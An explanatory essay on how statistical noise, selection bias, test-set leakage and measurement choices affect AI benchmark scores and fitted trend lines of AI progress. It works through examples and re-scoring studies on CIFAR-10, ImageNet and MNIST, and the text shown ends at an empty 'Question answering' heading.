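# Does noise in individual benchmark results distort long-run AI progress trends?

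## Scores, noise and trend lines

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to repair, with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. A model's score is the share of tasks it gets right, and readers take it as an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. Developers publish scores with nearly every new model. Analysts plot the scores of many models against their release dates, fit a line, and treat its slope as the speed of AI progress. Some fit the line only to record scores, which are those higher than any reported before (also called the "state of the art").

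Every point on such a chart is uncertain, and a short formula gives a first idea of how uncertain:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks the model got right and n is the number of tasks. It is the typical distance between the model's score on this test and the score it would get over all tasks of the same kind. For a model that gets 80% of 500 tasks right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The two scores are within about two standard errors of each other about 95% of the time, so a model that scores 80% on this test would probably score between 76.5% and 83.5% over all such tasks.

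Suppose each release truly gains two points on the one before it, so the newest model stands at 80% and its predecessor at 78%. Because both measured scores are noisy, the standard error of their difference is about 2.6 points, larger than that of either score. This is more than the real gain, so the older model would score higher in roughly one test out of five. The model from ten releases back stands at 60%, and that 20-point gap is seven times its own standard error, too large to attribute to chance. A test too noisy to rank consecutive releases reliably can therefore still show progress over ten releases.

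Score gaps that look respectable in a release announcement can easily be too small to distinguish from noise. In a test described in its newsletter, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmark results, ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. It varied the wording of the instructions and how randomly the model picks its words. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and with so few questions that six-point difference was not statistically significant.

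### Three kinds of luck

Noise in a score has three sources, which behave differently when someone repeats the measurement. Test-item luck comes from which tasks are in the test set. Another 500 bugs, collected in the same way, would have been a little easier or harder for this model. Training-run luck comes from random choices during training, such as the starting values of the model's internal weights (the "seed" fixes these choices), and it stays with the trained model permanently. Answer luck is the part of a score that changes when the same model answers the same tasks again.

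| What the tester repeats | Test-item luck | Training-run luck | Answer luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test set, same trained model | new draw | unchanged | new draw |
| New training run, same test set | largely unchanged | new draw | new draw |
| New answers, same model and tasks | unchanged | unchanged | new draw |

A single rerun gives another score that is just as subject to luck in the model's answers. Averaging over many reruns removes this answer luck, but it doesn't reduce test-item luck, because every rerun uses the same tasks.

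The standard-error formula covers test-item luck and answer luck together, provided that the model answers each task once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the two, under the names data noise and prediction noise, with millions of question-level results from many models. The variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance from the answers

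Wang also found that a simple model fits the data well. Most tasks are ones that a given model solves nearly always or nearly never, with a thinner spread in between. If the chances of success follow the particular U-shaped curve that he used, the total splits evenly, so a score of 80% on 500 tasks carries about 1.3 points of test-item luck and 1.3 points of answer luck. (Squared, added and rooted, they give the 1.8 points again.)

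Direct measurements of answer luck are close to that. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested six combinations of model and agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model must fix. They ran each combination ten times at each of two randomness settings. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, where Wang's curve would predict 1.2 to 1.5 for models with those scores. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the randomness to zero, which should make the model always pick its likeliest next word, did not reduce the variation. Small numerical differences in the computing hardware and software still change a word occasionally, and the effects accumulate over a long task. In one pair of runs, a model produced the same first 93 tokens (word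 pieces), then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run ended with a broken patch and the second with a correct one.

Scores tend to vary less between runs when answers are short. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, three runs of one model with randomness set to zero had a standard deviation of less than 0.5 points on every task measured. The chance selection of test questions was a much larger source of error. Scores can vary far more on tiny test sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) covers nine models with 20 runs each. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems so small that one question is worth about three points, the scores varied by up to 15 points.

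Training-run luck is the hardest source of noise to measure, because each measurement requires a training run. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models from scratch that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.2 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions to 2.2 on one of 100. They call this generally well below the 95% interval implied by the size of the test, which is true but a little generous, since it compares one standard deviation with nearly two standard errors. When one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, training-run luck was larger on five of their fourteen benchmark results, all from test sets of more than 3,500 questions (on one of the five, the models were still guessing). This is roughly what one would expect because,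 as Wang points out, a training seed does not affect each question independently. A bad run can lower scores on a whole class of questions at once, and a longer test does not average that out.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower data, can be much more erratic. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the random seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. They estimated the sampling error at ±3.4 points. Three runs are very few, though, and almost all of the spread comes from the one low run, which fell furthest behind on the logic questions. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents fine-tuned a small model, and the standard deviations over three seeds were mostly between one and three points, though one was 6.9.

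*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) lists retraining large language models with different random seeds among the measurements that are too expensive to make. The paper instead uses the variation in scores between the last saved states of a single training run. According to a post about the paper from Ai2, the researchers' institute, this variation correlates highly with the variation between seeds. Estimates of how much luck in training affects the scores of a frontier model, one at or near the highest measured capability when it came out, are therefore mostly extrapolated from much smaller models.

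### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The 2.6-point standard error between neighbours in the example above assumes that each model sat its own separate test. Usually both take the same one, and a paired comparison, which goes task by task, makes use of that. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

where the covariance measures how far the two succeed and fail on the same tasks. Similar models find the same tasks hard, so the subtraction is large.

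An example shows why pairing reduces noise. Suppose A solves 400 of 500 tasks and B solves 390. Both solve 355 and both fail 65, so those 420 tasks don't help show which model is better. Of the other 80, A alone solves 45 and B alone solves 35. The standard error of the difference is about the square root of 80, or nine tasks, which is 1.8 points. Without pairing, it would be 2.6 points. The paired figure agrees with Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. A's two-point lead is still not significant, but pairing has made the test more sensitive without adding any tasks.

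Wang calculates the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When both models score near 50%, two separate scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because pairing has already cancelled most of the test-item luck, leaving mainly answer luck. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the test-item part of a paired difference was less than half the answer part. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the answer part for two models trained onward from the same saved state.

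Paired comparison needs results for each task, and its error bars apply to pairs of models, so a leaderboard or trend chart can't show a single paired error bar beside each model. The cancellation still happens if every model on the chart took the same test, because an easy draw of tasks raises all their scores, even if no one has the data to calculate by how much.

### What a reported score consists of

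It helps to write a published score as a sum of four terms:

reported score = true ability at its date + shared error + individual error + selection bias

True ability here means the average score that a typical training run of the developer's method would get across all tasks of the kind being tested. This definition counts luck in a training run as error. A customer who buys a model from a lucky run does get a better model, but a rerun of the same method would probably score lower, so the luck is not evidence of progress in the field.

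Shared error moves every model on the chart up or down by the same amount, as an easy draw of tasks or a faulty answer key would. Individual error affects one model. It includes answer luck, training-run luck and the part of test-item luck specific to that model, which arises when the test happens to include many things it is good at. It also includes differences in set-up, which can have a larger effect than any of this luck. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

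Selection bias makes reported scores too high on average because people choose results for being high. A developer introduces it by trying several scaffolds and publishing the best score, and an analyst introduces it by plotting only records, since each record is the highest of many noisy scores.

A trend line has a level, which is how high it lies, and a slope, which is how fast it rises and hence the measured rate of progress. Between any two models on the line,

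slope = (change in ability + change in individual error + change in selection bias) ÷ time between them

The shared error has dropped out. If a test is three points too easy for everybody, a rise from 60% to 80% appears as a rise from 63% to 83%, and the level is wrong while the slope is right. (This stops working near 100%, where an easy test has no room left to add its three points, and on charts that join several different tests.)

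People who think noise does little harm to long-run trends argue that the other two errors also vanish from the slope. Individual errors are too high as often as too low, so they average out towards zero over many models. Proponents also think selection bias is either small or about the same from year to year, in which case it subtracts out as the shared error does. As evidence, they cite new test sets collected by the original procedure, on which older and newer models kept the same ranking.

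Critics can accept all of this for shared and individual errors but still object that developers and researchers publish the results that came out well. The resulting bias is rarely negative, and adding more results selected the same way does not shrink it. The critics conclude that AI progress looks faster than it is. Selection alone is enough to raise the level of the trend line, but it makes the slope too steep only if the bias is larger for recent models than for older ones.

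## Why unbiased errors nearly cancel in a trend

Averaging over many models cancels some kinds of error in individual results but not others. METR, which measures what AI models can do, relies on a version of the argument that such errors cancel for its own trend.

Regression textbooks list the conditions under which a fitted line recovers the true one. For a chart of scores against release dates, those in *Chapter 2 Basic Linear Regression*, from a text for actuaries, come down to four:

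- The errors average zero, so a score is as likely to be too high as too low.
- The errors are independent, so one model's luck says nothing about another's.
- The errors do not vary with date, either in their average or in their spread.
- No result is missing because of its value. The textbook's cautionary example is a study of the "top 50 managers", which picks its data points by the very outcome it wants to explain. A chart of record scores does the same.

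Critics dispute only the fourth condition, that every model's score appears on the chart, good or bad. It needs separate treatment, so this section assumes it holds.

### The error of a fitted slope

The slope of the usual best-fit line is a weighted sum of the scores:

slope = Σ (weight × score), with weight = (date − mean date) ÷ S

where S is the sum of the squared distances of all the dates from their mean. Early models have negative weights, late models have positive ones, and models near the middle of the period have weights close to zero. The weights add up to zero because the distances from a mean always do.

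Now split each score into a true value and an error. If true progress follows a straight line, the true values alone give exactly the right slope, so the error in the slope is the same weighted sum applied to the errors. When the errors average zero, so does their weighted sum, and the fitted slope is right on average. When they are also independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The squared weights add up to 1/S, which gives

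standard error of the slope = σ ÷ √S

where σ is the typical error of one score.

Analysts can estimate σ from how far the points scatter around the fitted line. That scatter includes real differences between models as well as noise. For example, a developer may release a small, cheap model in the same week as its flagship. On a chart that includes both, the real differences can easily exceed the noise, making the slope less certain than it would be with noise alone.

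### Twenty models over four years

In a simple example, 20 models are evenly spaced over four years, and their true scores rise by 10 points a year, from 40% to 80%. Each measured score has a random error of two points, which is about what a test of 500 tasks gives in this range.

Neighbouring releases are 4/19 of a year apart, or about eleven weeks, so the true gain between them is 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. The newer model scores lower when error reduces the difference by more than 2.1 points, or 0.74 standard errors. This happens about 23% of the time, so about four of the 19 neighbouring pairs come out in the wrong order.

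S is 29.5 and its square root is 5.4, so the standard error of the slope is 2 ÷ 5.4, or 0.37 points a year. The fitted slope falls between 9.3 and 10.7 points a year about 95% of the time. The chart therefore gives the rate of progress to within about 7%, even though nearly a quarter of consecutive comparisons point the wrong way.

Part of the reason is the number of models, but the length of the period matters more:

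| Models used to estimate the slope | Time between first and last | Standard error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 11 weeks | 13.4 |
| Five in a row | 10 months | 3.0 |
| Ten in a row | 23 months | 1.0 |
| First and last only | 4 years | 0.7 |
| All twenty | 4 years | 0.37 |

The difference between two models' scores has the same 2.8-point error whether the models are 11 weeks apart, like neighbours, or four years apart, like the first and last. Dividing that error by the time between the models gives an error in the yearly rate of about 13 points for neighbours and 0.7 points for the first and last. Including the other 18 models only halves the 0.7-point error.

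Doubling the number of models within the same four years would cut the standard error from 0.37 to 0.27. Spreading the original 20 models over eight years would cut it to 0.18. If developers keep releasing models at the same pace, an eight-year chart would have twice as many models over twice as many years, and its standard error would be 0.13.

Noise that hardly affects a four-year average can still hide a recent 20% acceleration in progress or create the appearance of one. Suppose an analyst fits one line to the first ten models and another to the last ten. Each slope has a standard error of about 1.0 points a year, and their difference has a standard error of 1.5. The later slope would have to be about three points a year steeper, 13 instead of 10, for the difference to be statistically significant.

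Errors in the scores of models at either end of the period also affect the slope far more than errors in the middle. If the last of the 20 models scores three points too high, the slope rises by 0.2 points a year. The same error in a model from the middle changes it by 0.01 points a year.

### When errors are related to each other or to the date

The errors on real charts are not independent, because developers often build several models from one base model, and these share whatever luck affected the base model's training run. If the 20 models are five families of four consecutive releases, and half of the error variance is luck shared within a family, the standard error of the slope rises from 0.37 to 0.57. The slope is still right on average, because a lucky family is as likely to come early as late.

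A change in the spread of the errors over time is also fairly harmless. If early models were evaluated on smaller tests and so have noisier scores, the slope's error bar needs recalculating, but the slope is still unbiased.

A change in the average error, however, biases the slope. If scores are accurate in the first year and the average error then grows by half a point a year, measured progress is half a point a year too fast. Adding models narrows the error bar but doesn't remove the bias. The scatter around the line doesn't reveal it either, since a steady drift in the errors looks exactly like progress.

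An accidental error at the end of a series can distort its trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured how fast the price of using AI models is falling, adjusted for their growing capability. Its first version covered January 2025 to August 2026 and found a fall of 0.73 a year in logarithms, or about 52%. The August prices came from live web pages, and those for all earlier months came from archived ones. The median change among models with a price in both July and August was zero, so the sharp drop in August came from the change of source. The revised version stops in July and finds a fall of 0.51 a year, or 40%. One bad month out of twenty had raised the logarithmic rate by more than two fifths because it came at the end.

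### Errors that every model shares

Adding the same error to every score doesn't change the fitted slope, because the slope is a weighted sum of the scores and the weights add up to zero. Random errors in 20 individual scores leave the height of the line at mid-period uncertain by about 0.45 points, but a shared three-point error shifts that height by the full three points, however many models are on the chart.

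This also makes the worked example slightly too pessimistic, because it treats all the noise as individual. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points here, not 2.8. Neighbours would then come out in the wrong order about 15% of the time, and the standard error of the slope would be 0.26. Models released four years apart probably overlap less in the tasks they fail than neighbours do, so the slope's true standard error is likely between 0.26 and 0.37.

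The errors don't cancel when the test set is harder for one generation of models than for another. Some test builders keep only questions that the models available at the time get wrong, which lowers those models' scores relative to a random sample of questions and affects later models less. Once a test is public, its questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score higher without being more capable.

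If one of these raises the scores of the last ten models by three points relative to the first ten, the fitted slope goes from 10 to 11.1 points a year, an error about three times the standard error. The points scatter only slightly more around the new line, so the fit still looks good on a chart and the calculated standard error rises only from 0.37 to about 0.40.

There is some evidence that real tests behave this way. To measure prices, Zhu built a single scale of capability from scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of these connect the older models to the newer ones, and he checked whether each worked the same way for both. The best check for leaked questions compares models from before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks are older than nearly every model on the scale, so he grouped models by release year instead. On six of the nine benchmarks with enough data,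 equally capable models from different years got different scores, even after he allowed for the flattening of scores near 100%. Leaked questions could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

Long trends have this problem even when each test is fair, because no single test lasts long enough. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the highest scores on major benchmarks between 2020 and 2025. These scores passed 90% at different times, so the set of tests that could still tell new models apart kept changing. Errors shared by all the scores on one test are not shared with the scores on another. In Wang's simple example, one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, but the second may just have had easier questions. On a chart that joins several tests, each join can therefore add a step up or down. Analysts can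 reduce these steps by running some models on both tests, as Zhu does with ten connecting benchmarks, but faults in those benchmarks then affect the whole scale.

### Noise on the horizontal axis

The errors so far have all been vertical, with scores too high or too low at a known date. Some charts have a measured capability along the bottom instead, such as a chart of price against capability. Random errors along the horizontal axis do bias the slope, and they flatten it:

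measured slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true values along the horizontal axis, and E is the variance of their errors. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in health research, gives this formula for errors that average zero, have the same variance everywhere and are unrelated to the true values or to each other.

The flattening happens because the models that appear furthest to the right are there partly through good luck. Their true capability and prices are closer to the middle than their scores would imply. Noise in the scores spreads the points horizontally, which makes the best-fit line too shallow. Adding more models doesn't correct this, because noise spreads their scores in the same way.

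Noise in the scores flattens the slope more when the models are closer in ability. If the noise is two points and true abilities typically differ from their average by 10 points, the slope is 4% too shallow. Among models released within a few months of each other, true abilities might differ from their average by only three points, and the slope would then be 31% too shallow.

Release dates can also be wrong if the aim is to measure when developers reached a capability. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it varies by about two months from one model to the next, a four-year trend would come out only about 2% too shallow, but a one-year trend would come out about 23% too shallow. This error makes progress look slower, which is the opposite of what critics worry about.

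Zhu's price index shows how large the effect can be when the horizontal variable is itself an estimate. The index comes from fitting

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

to the prices of models on sale in each month. The month effects trace the price of a fixed amount of capability. β is the slope of price against capability, so it measures how much more a buyer pays for a better model. With a little algebra, the change in the index from one month to the next is

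change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average listed price rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, by 0.07 a year in logarithms, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. The whole measured price fall therefore comes from the second term, so if noise flattens β, AI appears to be getting cheaper more slowly than it is.

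The noise in Zhu's capability estimates is also very uneven. The standard error of the median model is 0.135 on his scale, but the standard errors range from 0.033 to 3.337. He handled this in three ways, each with all ten connecting benchmarks and again without the six suspect ones:

| Treatment of the error in capability | Yearly price fall in logarithms, all ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
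|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Replace each estimate with random draws from its plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Zhu had committed to the random draws before running the analysis. But the draws don't depend on prices, so they scatter the models sideways and add the kind of noise that flattens a line. With the draws, β was typically 0.61 times the value he got when he ignored the error. He now says that this method biases β towards zero, that ignoring the error is also wrong, and that he does not know which approach is right for his data.

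Under the simple formula, a proper correction should make β steeper than the uncorrected value, but Zhu's correction made it shallower, with a median of 0.82 against 1.00. The formula assumes that every model has an error of the same size, which is far from true here, so it doesn't settle the question.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changes the ranking of models (the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.998), but it more than halves the price fall if the error is ignored. A scale can put models in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong, and β depends on those distances. Zhu's own check produced the suspect list, so the drop shows how sensitive the index is to those benchmarks, not that they are faulty. With the random draws, the drop from 0.51 to 0.34 could also be due to chance.

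Capability over time was much more stable in the same test. With the error ignored, average capability rose by 1.48 standard deviations using all ten benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six. This is only partly reassuring, because measuring in standard deviations would hide a stretch of the whole scale. Errors in capability distorted Zhu's price chart, which has capability on the horizontal axis, far more than they would distort a progress chart, which has it on the vertical axis.

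### Scores near 0% and 100%

Percentages are awkward for measuring progress near the top of a test, where a model can gain few points however much it improves. Many analysts therefore convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, as in Zhu's capability scale. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.

The conversion to log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the noise with it. A model that gets 48 of 50 questions right has a log-odds of 3.18. One more right answer adds 0.71, while one fewer subtracts 0.43, so good luck shifts the result more than bad luck of the same size in percentage points. A perfect score is a bigger problem because its log-odds are infinite, and the analyst has to substitute a finite value. Zhu treated scores of 100% as 99.9%, which has a log-odds of 6.9.

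For a model whose true rate is 96% on a test of 50 questions, the average log-odds under this rule is about 3.66, while the true value is 3.18. A model with a true rate of 4% has the same error in the other direction. If the true rates of a developer's models rose from 4% to 96%, the chart would show a gain about 15% too large, even if every raw score was right on average and no results were omitted. The size of the bias depends partly on the arbitrary value that replaces a perfect score. If the analyst used 99%, the average for the 96% model would be 3.36.

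Longer tests mostly remove the problem. With 500 questions, the bias at 96% is about 0.02. The problem also depends on how many scores lie at the extremes, and in Zhu's data only 89 of 4,605 were exactly 0% or 100%. Halving how far he moved those scores inward changed the yearly price fall from 0.50 to 0.49.

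## Old models re-scored on new test sets

The way researchers use benchmarks could produce an error that grows over time, which would distort the slope of a trend line. A developer tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the test set, which favours versions that happen to suit those particular questions. Other developers build on the winner and repeat the process. Researchers call the result adaptive overfitting, meaning gains that come from repeatedly adjusting models to the same test set and do not carry over to new data. If it accumulates, the newest models' scores are inflated the most.

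Between 2018 and 2020, several teams looked for overfitting by collecting a second test set with the same procedure as the first and scoring older and newer models on both. Overfitted models should score lower on the new set, and the newest models' scores should drop the most.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train image-recognition models on 50,000 of them and test them on the other 10,000. By 2018 they had been doing this for almost ten years.

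For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set from the larger image collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They looked up the search keyword behind each original image. One author picked about 9,000 candidates, following the written instructions given to the original student labellers, and a second author discarded the unclear ones. From the rest, the team drew about 2,000 images with the same mix of keywords as the original. They ran no model on the new images until the set was complete.

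"Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?" (2018) re-scored 30 image classifiers on a new test set built to resemble the original, and all 30 scored lower. Two standard designs, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93% accuracy to about 85%. The best model fell only from 97% to 93%, so its lead over a standard ResNet grew from four points to eight.

A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the CIFAR-10 comparison to 34 models and built a new test set for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers usually tune their models on the same fixed set of 50,000 ImageNet images they use to report scores, which makes overfitting more likely.

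The team collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied nearly all the originals, starting with pictures from the year after the original collection ended. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 photographs and tick those that showed a named object. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who tick it, which roughly measures how clearly it shows the object. The workers also judged a sample of the original images without knowing which they were. The team then chose ten new photographs per category so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

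| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models re-scored | 34 | 67 |
| New images | about 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in score | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Best model, old and new score | 98.4% and 95.5% | 82.9% and 72.2% |
| Largest change of rank | 4 places | 5 places (top 50 models) |
| Slope of new score against old | 1.69 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) | 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19) |

The order of the models hardly changed, and those that changed places had almost the same score. The four best ImageNet models, for instance, were within 0.4 points of each other on the old images. On the new ones they all scored 72.1% or 72.2%, and the one that had been fourth came first.

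The slope in the last row is from a line fitted to the models' new scores plotted against their old ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a one-point gain on the old test came with a one-point gain on the new one. If overfitting had grown over time, part of the later gains would be missing from the new test, so the slope should be below 1 or the line should flatten at the top. Both slopes were above 1, and neither line flattened.

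### Where the lost points went

The fall in scores is large. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress. They split it into three parts:

fall in score = effect of reusing the old test + difference between the two kinds of images + luck in drawing the new ones

Luck is too small. With 10,000 new images, it moves a score by a point at most (at 95% confidence). The slopes argue against reuse as the main cause, and so does another check. The team trained five copies of a model called ResNet-50, each time holding back a different 50,000 of the ordinary training images to serve as a test. If years of tuning had fitted models to the official test images, the copies should have done worse on the held-back ones. Scored on whether the right category was among the model's five best guesses, they got 92.6%, against 92.5% on the official images and 84.7% on the rebuilt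 set. (Tuning may have favoured the training images too, so this check is not airtight.)

That leaves a difference between the images. The team built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and changed only how clear a picture had to be:

| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
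| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Clearest ten per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels, and the models' scores lie close to a straight line on each. But the choice of rule changes the average score by 14 points, as much as the range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the modern period in image recognition. The level of a benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a detail of data cleaning that few readers see.

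The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the matched set's 0.73. So the new images seemed at least as clear as the old ones, yet every model scored lower on them.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. In their analogy, a collector has trick coins that always land heads and looks for matching coins in a pile of 10,000 fair ones. He flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About ten pass by luck, and only new flips would show that they aren't trick coins.

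The image workers were the flips. Only about ten of them judged each picture, so a mediocre photograph sometimes got a high selection frequency by chance. This happened more often among the Flickr candidates, which were a mixed lot, than among the ImageNet originals, which had already passed a quality check. Of two pictures with the same measured frequency, the Flickr one was therefore probably less clear. The error in each measurement was as likely to be up as down, but choosing images by the measurement turned it into a bias. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplest model, the matched set is a blend:

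share with ImageNet's clarity = n ÷ (n + k)

With n workers per picture, a share k/(n + k) of the set is in effect no clearer than an unfiltered Flickr pool, where k depends on how much clarity varies among the candidates. With an illustrative k = 4, that share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers to judge every new image and a sample of the old ones. The originals averaged 85.2% and the new images 80.7%, so the new set was less clear after all. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the team screened its workers more strictly. The bias also appeared in the 2019 data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

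Reweighting the new images to match the clarity of the old ones cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7 when the new measurements were taken at face value. Measurements from 40 workers still contain some noise, though, and two ways of correcting for it reduced the drop to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The paper's final estimate is 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. According to the paper, the remaining drop could be smaller still, because the analysis did not model differences in strictness between workers.

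The correction also lowered the slope for the models in the comparison from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, and the scores still followed a straight line. On ImageNet, then, a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to about a one-point gain on new images, and the apparent extra gain came mostly from the matching. The remaining 3.6-point gap could come from leftover differences between the images, overfitting or both.

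### The lost MNIST digits

Recht and colleagues had noted that their method could not detect one kind of overfitting. If reusing a test raised every model's score by about the same amount, the order and slope would look normal, and the drop on the new test could not be distinguished from one caused by slightly harder images. Detecting this overfitting would take new test data from exactly the same source as the old.

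MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the 1990s, had extra test data. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest went missing. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that researchers now widely consider the benchmark too easy, but its age makes it useful here because hundreds of papers had reported results on the same 10,000 digits.

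Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the 50,000 MNIST test digits left out of the official test set. They wrote a program to crop, shrink and centre digits from the government handwriting collection behind MNIST, and adjusted it until its output matched the published training digits almost pixel for pixel. As a check, they tested a classic network on the official test digits, where its error rate was 0.82%, and on their reconstructions of the same digits, where it was 0.81%.

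On the recovered digits, error rates were consistently a little higher:

| Model | Error on official 10,000 digits | Error on recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| TFKR-b | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| TFKR-d | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| TFKR-c | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
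| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| TFKR-a | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The best model keeps its rank, but two neighbouring pairs swap places, LeNet-5 with TFKR-b and VGG-11 with ResNet-18. (The TFKR models are entries from a public MNIST challenge.) The models in each pair were only 0.04 percentage points apart on the official test digits, or four digits out of 10,000.

Most of the individual increases are within the margin of error, but a rise in all ten is unlikely to be chance alone. Yadav and Bottou conclude that the harm from reusing the test set is real but "far less severe than feared", and they attribute the stable ranking to comparing models on the same digits. The official 10,000 test digits were also not quite a random draw from the 60,000, since nearly half are unusually clean digits by only 48 writers, which may explain some of the extra errors.

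### How much of the gain carried over

The slopes above 1 suggest that the old tests understated progress, but for CIFAR-10 this is mostly because accuracy flattens near 100%, which compressed the best models' gains more on the easier old test. Measured by relative error rates, the old CIFAR-10 test overstated progress. In the 2018 study, errors on the new images roughly doubled for simple models such as a standard ResNet and tripled for some stronger ones.

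Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of what a harder test does to scores. Each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill s, and its expected score is

score = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Reversing Φ turns a score into a "probit", so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. When the new images are harder but equally varied, every model's probit falls by the same amount and the order stays the same. When they are also more varied, σ is larger and the gaps between the models' probits shrink in proportion.

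CIFAR-10 fits the first case well. Lowering every model's probit by 0.47 predicts new scores of 69.0% for the weakest of the 34 models, 85.2% for a standard ResNet and 95.3% for the best model. The actual scores were 67.9%, 85.2% and 95.5%. A single shift in difficulty accounts for the drops of 15, 8 and 3 points, and it produces the slope of 1.69 without any extra progress by the newer models.

The next table uses published scores to compare a weak model with the strongest one on three benchmarks. Each figure is the strongest model's gain over the weak one on the new test divided by its gain on the old test, so a figure below 1 means the old test overstated the gain.

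| Benchmark | Models compared | Percentage points | Log-odds | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest and best of 34 | 1.83 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet (before correction) | AlexNet and best of 67 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours and TFKR-a | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On the two scales that account for the 100% ceiling, the gain on the new tests is 0.91 to 1.04 times the original gain. Sampling noise alone gives these ratios a standard error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10, 0.03 on ImageNet and 0.08 on MNIST, where the best model made only 24 mistakes on the official digits. Only the ImageNet ratios are clearly below 1.

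If overfitting caused the whole ImageNet shortfall, the old test overstated the progress since AlexNet by 6% to 10%. But more varied new images or a few more ambiguous labels would produce the same shortfall. Ambiguous labels lower the best models' scores the most on these scales. Either way, the effect on the slope is small compared with the effect on the level, since nearly every model scored more than ten points lower on the new test set.

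### Question answering

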